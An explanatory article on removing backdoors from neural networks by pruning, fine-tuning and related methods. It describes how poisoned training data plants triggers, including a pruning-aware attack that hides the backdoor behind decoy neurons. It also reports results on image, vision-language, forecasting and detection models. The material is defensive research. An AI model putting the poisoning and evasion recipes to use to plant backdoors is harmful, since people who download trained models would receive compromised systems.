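# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Pruning, Fine-Tuning and Distillation

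## What a backdoor is and what a repair method has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American traffic signs that was nearly as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but labelled 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

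Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing, so many users send the job to an outside company or download a network that a stranger has already trained. Whoever did the training may have planted a backdoor, and the user has only the finished network. The user can try to repair it by changing its internal numbers until the trigger stops working, which many papers call "purification".

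### Neurons, channels, weights and loss

An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives out a probability for each class. In between it computes in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers, its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer $i$ the rule is

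$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\phi$ the non-linear function. The commonest choice of $\phi$, the ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can stay silent on a given image. A neuron that is almost inactive on all clean inputs is dormant.

Most layers in an image network are convolutional. In such a layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the whole picture, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses "pruning a neuron" to mean removing a whole channel, as do most later papers on convolutional networks.

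A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels in the training data, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss. Training does not check whether the labels are correct.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of the training images at random, paints a white square of three by three pixels in the lower right corner of each, and changes all their labels to "airplane". Training then runs as usual. The altered images come from all ten classes, so the white square is the only feature they share that predicts the label. Weights that respond to the square by pushing the output towards "airplane" therefore lower the loss on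 these images without raising it on the other 45,000, which lack the square. After training, the network still classifies an ordinary frog correctly, but it classifies a frog with the white square as an airplane.

The attack depends mostly on the false labels. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated it but stamped the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label stayed correct. This version failed, with only one class exceeding 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. The network could already classify those images by their content, so training did little to make it rely on the patch.

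Testing the finished network on clean images does not reveal the backdoor. Gu and his co-authors tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

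A backdoor can also survive when a network is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded network might do. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network derived from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. In the last convolutional layer of the backdoored American network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. This observation led to the idea of pruning dormant neurons.

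### Two scores, and an example

Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Tsipras and colleagues write the second as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

where $f$ is the network, $T$ adds the trigger to image $x$, $y$ is the true class and $t$ the target. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out images that already belong to the target class. An airplane that the network calls an airplane is no evidence of a backdoor.

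Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 triggered images, and none of the triggered images shows an airplane. The tester runs both sets through the network before and after a repair. The counts below are invented but realistic.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images with the right answer | 935 | 915 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Triggered images classified as "airplane" | 990 | 30 |
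| Attack success rate | 99% | 3% |
| Triggered images with the right answer | 8 | 880 |

The repair cut the attack success rate by 96 points and clean accuracy by two points. The 30 remaining successes are not necessarily traces of the backdoor, because a network without a backdoor also makes mistakes. If it misclassifies 65 images in 1,000 and the errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about seven of them will be "airplane" by chance. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with too little poison to plant a backdoor and accepted them as controls only if the attack success rate was under 5%. The accepted networks scored from 0.6% to 4.5%, so a repaired model should not be judged against a rate of zero.

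The last row of the table shows that, after the repair, 90 triggered images get neither the attacker's answer nor the right one, so the backdoor has stopped working on them but the network still cannot recognise them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, calls the share of triggered images that get the right answer "robust accuracy". It found that the gap between disabling the backdoor and recovering the right answers grows with the number of classes.

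Neither main score means much alone. A repair that wrecked the network so badly that it answered "cat" to everything would bring the attack success rate to zero, with a clean accuracy of 10%. BackdoorBench therefore also combines the two into a defence effectiveness rating,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - c),$$

where $a$ is the fall in attack success rate and $c$ the fall in clean accuracy, both written as fractions. The repair in the table scores (1 + 0.96 − 0.02)/2 = 0.97, the wrecked network about 0.58, and doing nothing 0.5. If either score rises after a repair, the rating counts its fall as zero, so a gain in clean accuracy earns nothing.

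### What the defender has, and what is missing

The defender in this setting has the network's weights and a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples. In BackdoorBench, the clean set for fine-tuning methods is usually 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, has never seen the poisoned data, and may not know whether the network has a backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a trusted clean set as a standard assumption and reports that nearly 60% of the defences are applied after training.

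A defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success rate, because that requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. Researchers testing a repair method can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves. A repair method is only usable if its settings, such as how many neurons to prune or how long to train, can be chosen using clean data alone. Published tests do not always meet this condition. For example, Xu and colleagues report runs of one pruning method in which the pruning threshold was chosen using the attack success rate on the test set.

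Other ways to deal with a suspect network each need something extra. One is to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for the smallest patch for each class that makes the network assign any image to that class. If the patch for one class is far smaller than the rest, the method treats it as an estimate of the trigger and uses it to remove the backdoor. This works when a single small pattern activates the backdoor in any image, but attackers have since designed triggers for which no such pattern exists.

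Another is to filter the training data, but someone who downloaded only the finished network doesn't have that data. Tsipras and his co-authors hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the whole set by that classifier's loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. A person looking through those 300 would notice the false labels.

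Retraining from scratch on trusted data would settle the matter, since a network that never met the poison has no backdoor to remove. Wang and colleagues give the reasons why it is often not an option. The user may lack the computing power and the expertise, or have an unusual task for which no other supplier exists. Where the user has only the network and some validation data, retraining is impossible. A clean set of 2,500 images is enough to adjust a network that already works, but it is a poor substitute for the 50,000 that trained it. (The small networks in most experiments would in fact be cheap to retrain. They stand in for larger ones that would not be.)

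### The attacks that recur

Experiments on repair draw on a fairly stable set of attacks:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on some training images and changes their labels to the target class, as in the white-square example.
- Blended mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used a Hello Kitty picture and random noise, and with the noise reached over 97% attack success from 115 poisoned samples.
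- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field and adds no new content to it.
- Input-Aware, by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for every image, and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image.
- SSBA, by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a short text string in each image as invisible noise, so that the noise differs from image to image.
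- LF, by Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, adds a smooth pattern without the sharp, high-frequency traces by which a detector can recognise most other triggers.
- Trojan, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, works backwards from a trained network to a patch that strongly excites chosen neurons, and then retrains the network to obey the patch.
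- Clean-label attacks leave every label correct. Tsipras and his co-authors first distort the target-class images a little, so that they are hard to classify without the trigger. SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), overlays faint wavy stripes.

Attacks that change the labels are called "dirty-label", and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts the whole literature into dirty-label and clean-label attacks. BadNets, Blended, SSBA, LF and the clean-label attacks only require the attacker to tamper with the training data, while WaNet, Input-Aware and Trojan require control of the training itself.

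### The usual test bed

Most comparisons of repair methods use BackdoorBench or settings close to it. The 2024 version implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, over four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. Papers most often report results for CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and a ResNet-18 or its variant PreAct-ResNet-18. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, and 18 is the number of layers. The PreAct variant puts the operations inside each block in a different order. With ordinary training on clean data, PreAct-ResNet-18 reaches 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a useful baseline for judging the accuracy of a repaired network.

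A good result on this test bed is weaker evidence than it looks. Most defences deal with BadNets easily, while Blended resists most of them on all four datasets, so results depend heavily on which attacks a paper includes. Most defences also do clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Yet Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet.

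A flaw in the benchmark also affects its accuracy figures for WaNet, Input-Aware and a third attack, BPP. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end so that the weights can settle. For these three attacks, BackdoorBench uses a schedule copied from much longer runs. The schedule first reduces the step size at the 100th pass through the data, but training stops at that pass, so the reduction never happens. As a result, the networks are less accurate than they should be before any repair. When Xu and his co-authors replaced the schedule, the accuracy of a network trained by the WaNet recipe with almost no poison rose from 91.50% to 94.18%. A repair that involves further training can recover some of the lost accuracy and so seem to improve the network.

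To separate such effects, they put a never-poisoned twin through the same repair. The twin is a second network trained with the same recipe, but with no poison or too little to plant a backdoor. Ten Blended images among 50,000 raised the attack success rate to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a network that had seen none, so they cut the number to one for that attack.

Anyone who claims to have repaired a network has to answer three questions. Is the backdoor gone, or is the attack success rate low only for the exact trigger the researchers tested? How much clean accuracy did the repair lose and how much trusted data did it need, and would the same be true for an otherwise identical network that was never poisoned? Can the backdoor come back if someone trains the repaired model a little further or changes the trigger?

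## Dormant neurons and fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in the American traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues based a repair method, fine-pruning, on this finding. If a backdoor depends on neurons that do nothing else, removing them should remove the backdoor and leave the rest of the network intact. Many papers still use fine-pruning as a baseline.

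### The argument

A backdoored network performs both its ordinary task and the backdoor task with no more neurons than a clean network of the same design uses for the ordinary task alone, so the ordinary task must leave spare capacity. Engineers who shrink networks to save computing time had already found that they could remove a large share of the neurons without hurting accuracy.

Liu and colleagues hold that the backdoor occupies the network's spare neurons, those that are dormant on clean inputs. They plotted average activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face-recognition network and found that some neurons that were inactive for clean faces were clearly active for triggered ones. They found the same pattern in a speech network. Gu and colleagues also had evidence that such neurons cause the misbehaviour. When they multiplied the input weights of these neurons by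 ten, the retrained Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs fell by another 12 points, to 49.7%, while its clean accuracy fell by less than four points.

If both claims hold, removing the dormant neurons removes the backdoor. It should also leave the network's answers on clean images unchanged, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing to those answers.

The network's spare capacity is hard to dispute, but it does not imply that the backdoor uses dormant neurons. The spare capacity could be spread thinly over all the neurons, and the backdoor would then share them with the ordinary task. Only experiments can show which neurons the backdoor uses, and in 2018 the evidence came from a few networks.

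### The algorithm

The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the mean activation of each neuron $k$,

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the clean images. The defender then removes the neuron with the lowest mean, measures clean accuracy, removes the next lowest, and carries on until clean accuracy has dropped past a limit set in advance. All of this takes only forward passes through the network and no training.

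Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features more sparsely and removing a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more. Gu and colleagues had found neurons dedicated to the trigger in the same layer of their traffic-sign networks. Their handwritten-digit networks had filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer, but their traffic-sign networks did not, perhaps because signs and triggers appear at many sizes and angles in the traffic images.

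As pruning proceeds, clean accuracy and attack success go through three phases. At first neither changes, because the least active neurons, which are pruned first, respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then attack success drops while clean accuracy holds steady, as pruning removes neurons that respond only to the trigger. Finally, pruning removes neurons that the network uses for clean inputs, and clean accuracy falls.

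The defender sees only clean accuracy, which stays flat until that last phase, and so cannot tell when the backdoor stops working. The only safe rule is to keep pruning until accuracy drops. In the experiments, attack success fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, so a defender who stopped at half would have left the backdoor largely intact.

### Three networks

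Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoors from earlier work. They trained the face network on photographs of 1,283 people, pasting sunglasses onto the faces of 180 of them and labelling those images as the target person. They added 300 recordings with a noise pattern to 3,000 clean recordings of spoken digits, and labelled each added recording as the next digit up. For traffic signs, they added a copy of every training image with a Post-it note on the sign and a random wrong label. They stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

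| Network | Trigger | Attacker's aim | Attack success before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Sunglasses | One chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | Noise pattern | The next digit | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | Any wrong class | 98% | 35% |

The 35% for traffic signs needs some care. Any wrong answer counts for this attacker, so Liu and colleagues defined attack success there as

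$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

with $A$ for accuracy on each kind of image. On this measure too, a network without a backdoor scores above zero, since a sticker on a sign makes it harder to read. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, an honest network got 90.0% of plain signs right and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, which works out at an "attack success" of 9%. Some of the 35% is therefore ordinary error, but probably not most of it.

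### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to evade their own defence. Their pruning-aware attacker, who controls the training, makes clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons by confining both the ordinary task and the backdoor to a small part of the layer. The other neurons are decoys that stay dormant on every input, so the defender prunes them first and the backdoor survives.

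In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant for clean and triggered faces alike. Pruning eventually disabled the backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. The traffic-sign backdoor stayed strong even as clean accuracy fell. Before any defence, the new backdoors worked as well as the old ones for faces and speech, and only slightly less well for traffic signs, where attack success was 90% instead of 99%.

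A backdoor does not need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways it can share neurons with the ordinary task. Because a ReLU's output has no upper limit, a trigger can excite a neuron much more strongly than clean inputs do. A trigger could also silence neurons that clean inputs normally activate. Ranking neurons by their mean activation on clean data misses both kinds of backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a silent neuron

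Fine-tuning means training the network a little further on the clean set, usually in small steps. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a well-known image network, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor, even though it seems an obvious way to overwrite one.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with respect to that weight. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on an image, a tiny change to its weights doesn't change the network's output, so their gradients are zero for that image.

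A network with two neurons is enough to show the effect. Let $p$ measure how much a picture looks like an airplane, and let $q$ be 1 if the white square is present and 0 if not. The network computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(p), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(4q - 1), \qquad z = h_1 + 2h_2,$$

and answers "airplane" when the score $z$ is above 2. A clean frog with $p = 0.5$ gives $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $z = 0.5$ and the answer is correct. With the white square, $h_2 = 3$ and $z = 6.5$, so the network calls the frog an airplane.

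Now fine-tune on the clean frog, with a desired score of 0 and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is $\delta = z = 0.5$. For neuron $j$, let $s_j$ be the sum that goes into the ReLU, $b_j$ the bias and $v_j$ the weight on the neuron's output. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \delta h_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = \delta v_j \phi'(s_j),$$

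where $\phi'$, the slope of the ReLU, is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. The gradient for an incoming weight is the bias gradient times the input on that weight.

| On the clean frog | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum before the ReLU | 0.5 | −1 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient for the bias | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient for the incoming weight | 0.25 | 0 |

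One step of size 0.4 lowers the clean score from 0.5 to 0.225. The triggered score falls from 6.5 to 6.225, still far above 2, because neuron 2 adds the same 6 as before. Training on more clean frogs will not change this contribution. Deleting neuron 2 from the original network lowers the triggered score to 0.5.

The zero-gradient argument explains how fine-tuning can fail, but it does not reliably predict when it will fail in a real network. The gradient is exactly zero only if the neuron is silent on every image in the clean set, and a neuron with a low mean may still fire on a few. More importantly, $p$ and $q$ are fixed in the example, while in a deep network a neuron's inputs come from earlier layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers, because other neurons depend on them, and this can alter how a silent neuron responds to the trigger. Something like this may have happened in the face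 network, where fine-tuning alone cut attack success from 100% to 0% even though the backdoor neurons were easy to see.

### Pruning and fine-tuning together

Fine-pruning prunes the network first and then fine-tunes what is left. Against an ordinary attacker, pruning removes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning might leave unchanged, and fine-tuning restores the accuracy lost in pruning. Against a pruning-aware attacker, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the backdoor is in neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning can change their weights.

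Liu and colleagues report these results for the two attackers. (The starting rates differ by a point or so from those they give for pruning alone.)

| Network and attacker | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
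| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign networks gained accuracy, which suggests their original training had stopped too early.

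To compare strategies, Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, both as fractions, and the attacker's utility is the negative of that. For the speech network, the defender's utilities are:

| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The defender does better with fine-pruning whichever attack is used, and so doesn't need to guess which one to expect. An attacker who knows this should choose the ordinary attack, but gains less than 0.02 by doing so.

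In their accompanying explanation, Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works as well as fine-pruning against a pruning-aware attacker, so an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This is roughly right for traffic signs but not for the speech network, where fine-tuning left the pruning-aware attack with a 52.0% success rate and fine-pruning reduced it to zero. There, an attacker who expects fine-tuning does better with the pruning-aware attack. Clean data can change a shared neuron because its gradient is non-zero, but the change isn't directed at removing the trigger. If the white square fed into neuron 1 in the example above, the gradient for that weight would still contain the factor $q$, which is zero in every clean picture, so fine-tuning could weaken the trigger only indirectly, by changing the neuron's bias or outgoing weight.

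The game also includes only two attacks. Liu and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning continues training from a starting point the attacker chose. An attacker might find weights from which training on clean data settles at a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor, and they could not guarantee otherwise. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase the backdoor, because in the limit fine-tuning becomes training from scratch, but they left open how much is enough. All their networks were convolutional with ReLUs, and they cautioned that the method might not work on other designs.

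### Dormancy in later tests

The pruning-aware attacker deliberately made clean and triggered inputs share neurons, but this can also happen unintentionally. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained the sunglasses backdoor while varying ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and found networks in which clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-pruning reduced attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97% on the sunglasses network in their comparison, and from 99.82% to 99.69% on a traffic-sign network with a Post-it trigger. It brought attack success below 20% for every trigger in only one of the nine backdoored networks they tested. Because they were looking for counterexamples, these results don't establish how often dormancy fails in practice, but they do show that fine-pruning's success on faces in 2018 depended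 partly on how that network happened to be trained.

Clean-label poisoning gives another reason to expect shared neurons, because the trigger appears only on training examples that really belong to the target class. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, tested this with spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time. They ranked neurons by firing rate on clean inputs and pruned until accuracy had fallen by four points, without fine-tuning. Attack success did not change in three of six combinations of network and dataset. In the others it fell by at most 28 points, and the largest drops varied so much between training runs that they may be due to chance. They conclude that the trigger had ended up in neurons that the network also uses to classify clean inputs. That is plausible, though the pruning test alone cannot confirm it.

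Fine-pruning has had erratic results on large vision-language models, which reply in text to an image and a question or instruction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted six backdoors in each of two models, for captioning and for answering questions. With a BadNets patch, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5's captions from 99.4% to 0.6%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 98.4%. In Qwen3-VL's captions, the rate was still 96.9% after fine-pruning, compared with 59.0% after plain fine-tuning.

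Fine-pruning got attack success below 20% in ten of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and plain fine-tuning did so in seven. Five of those seven were in question answering with Qwen3-VL, where fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on clean questions from about 84% to between 9% and 65%. Fine-pruning kept that score at 84% or more, so pruning first helped there. But it never reduced the Blended attack's success rate below 55%, and a defender cannot tell in advance which backdoors it will remove.

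In forecasting, pruning adds little to fine-tuning. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that pull a forecast towards a pattern the attacker chose. They measured the error between triggered forecasts and that pattern, so a larger error means a better defence. On PEMS03, a road-traffic dataset, a simple fixed trigger gave an error of 17.8 with no defence, 30.9 after fine-tuning and 31.6 after fine-pruning. For BackTime, an attack that adapts its trigger to each input, the corresponding errors were 14.2, 18.2 and 19.7.

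The clearest failure is in object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each one. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested two kinds of backdoor, one that makes the detector give an object the attacker's label and one that makes it miss the object. The defender had 500 clean images for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 100 for MTSD, a collection of street scenes with traffic signs.

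| Median attack success after | Pascal VOC | MTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 72.2% |
| Pruning | 96.7% | 87.0% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7% | 74.7% |

Pruning before fine-tuning gave slightly worse results than fine-tuning alone. Dunnett and colleagues then varied the amount of pruning from 10% to 90% to see whether they had pruned too little. Attack success for the mislabelling backdoors fell below half only with more than 50% pruning in one detector, 60% in another and 70% in the third. By then the detectors had also lost much of their ability to find objects in clean pictures, and they were no better at recognising objects that carried the trigger. Attack success had fallen because the detectors were finding too few objects to give many of them the attacker's label. For the backdoors that make objects vanish, attack success rose steadily with pruning, because every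 object the detector misses counts as a success for the attacker.

Shared neurons would explain much of this. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) sorts filters into four kinds: those that matter mainly to the backdoor, those that matter mainly to the ordinary task, hybrid filters that matter to both, and redundant ones that matter to neither. Pruning a hybrid filter damages both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Ranking by dormancy handles hybrid filters especially badly because clean inputs activate them, so they come late in the pruning order, when the defender is about to stop. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes it, instead selects neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise, whether or not they are dormant on clean inputs.

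## Finding trigger-sensitive neurons without the trigger

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by how quiet they are on clean images. A defender really wants to know how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor, which is a different property. A silent neuron may simply be redundant, and a busy one may carry the trigger. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, define this contribution for neuron $k$ as

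$$\zeta_k = L_{\text{bd}}(f) - L_{\text{bd}}(f_{-k}),$$

where $f_{-k}$ is the network without that neuron and $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the average loss on triggered inputs, measured against their true labels. If $\zeta_k$ is large, deleting the neuron helps the network classify triggered inputs correctly, so the neuron is trigger-sensitive, whether or not it is dormant. The formula takes neurons one at a time, so it can miss a backdoor that several neurons carry jointly.

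Computing $\zeta_k$ takes triggered inputs, so the defender has to use some other quantity that needs only the weights and the clean set.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, began with three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to maximize the loss on clean images. For the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image carried a trigger.

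Wu and Wang's explanation is that a small change to the weights can wake a backdoor neuron on a clean image. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain fine-tuning shows this if neuron 2, which detects the white square, also responds a little to the ordinary brightness $r$ of the corner:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(p), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(4q + r - 0.6), \qquad z = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

As before, $p$ measures resemblance to an airplane, $q$ is 1 if the square is present, and the answer is "airplane" when $z$ is above 2. For a clean frog with $p = r = 0.5$, the sum in neuron 2 is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0 and $z = 0.5$. If we raise all incoming weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, the sum becomes 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, neuron 2 adds 0.68 to the score, and $z$ rises to 1.38.

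This doesn't work for every silent neuron. In the original version of neuron 2, the sum $4q - 1$ would still be −0.6 after the same change. A perturbation can activate a neuron only if the neuron is already fairly close to firing, or if changes in earlier layers bring it there.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning turns the observation into a repair. It gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

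$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha L(m \odot w, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The procedure is:

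1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Draw a random perturbation, then move it one gradient step in the direction that raises the clean loss, keeping it within the limits.
3. Move the mask values one step in the direction that lowers the combined objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
5. Prune every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, and leave the others as they were.

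In the example, setting the mask value of neuron 2 to 0 lowers the frog's worst-case score from 1.38 to 0.7 and changes nothing on clean images. Doing the same to neuron 1 would lower the score of a clean airplane with $p = 3$ from 3 to 0, which the first term penalises. The random start in step 2 matters because an inactive neuron has no gradient, which is why fine-tuning could miss neuron 2. About three in ten random starts activate neuron 2, and the gradient step can then increase its activation.

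Wu and Wang used $\epsilon = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so the method has few numbers to learn and a small clean set can be enough. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, would cancel an equal change to a neuron's weights and bias. In networks that use it, the method instead perturbs and masks the layer's own scale and shift parameters.

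With a clean set of 500 images, attack success fell as follows (averages over five runs):

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, large steps | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 2.95% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blended | 100% | 10.20% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-Aware, one target | 98.49% | 1.70% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-Aware, all classes as targets | 92.88% | 1.83% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
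| Clean-label patch | 99.94% | 1.17% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.28% |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | – | 7.04 points | 2.00 points | 1.47 points |

Fine-tuning with large steps reduced attack success almost as much but lost nearly five times as much accuracy. The method depends on the perturbation. When Wu and Wang learned masks without it, attack success stayed high throughout the optimisation. Pruning the lowest-ranked neurons could still disable the backdoor, but it also lowered clean accuracy, because some of those neurons served the ordinary task.

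### Unlearning the ordinary task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deliberately damage the network and observe how it recovers. They first train it to increase its loss on the clean set until accuracy is no better than guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Since the clean set has no triggers, this mostly destroys performance on the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor working. The damaged network tends to assign every image to the attacker's target class, so the defender can also identify that class.

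The method then freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learns a mask over whole filters that restores as much clean accuracy as possible:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta).$$

Finally, the defender goes back to the original network and prunes the filters whose mask value has dropped close to zero.

Unlearning changes every weight, but recovery can only turn down whole filters. If it could change every weight too, it would just undo the unlearning. Li and colleagues say that the network reuses backdoor neurons to compensate for its lost clean features, and that low mask values identify these neurons. A simpler explanation may be enough: in a network that calls everything an airplane, turning down the filters that push towards "airplane" lowers the clean loss.

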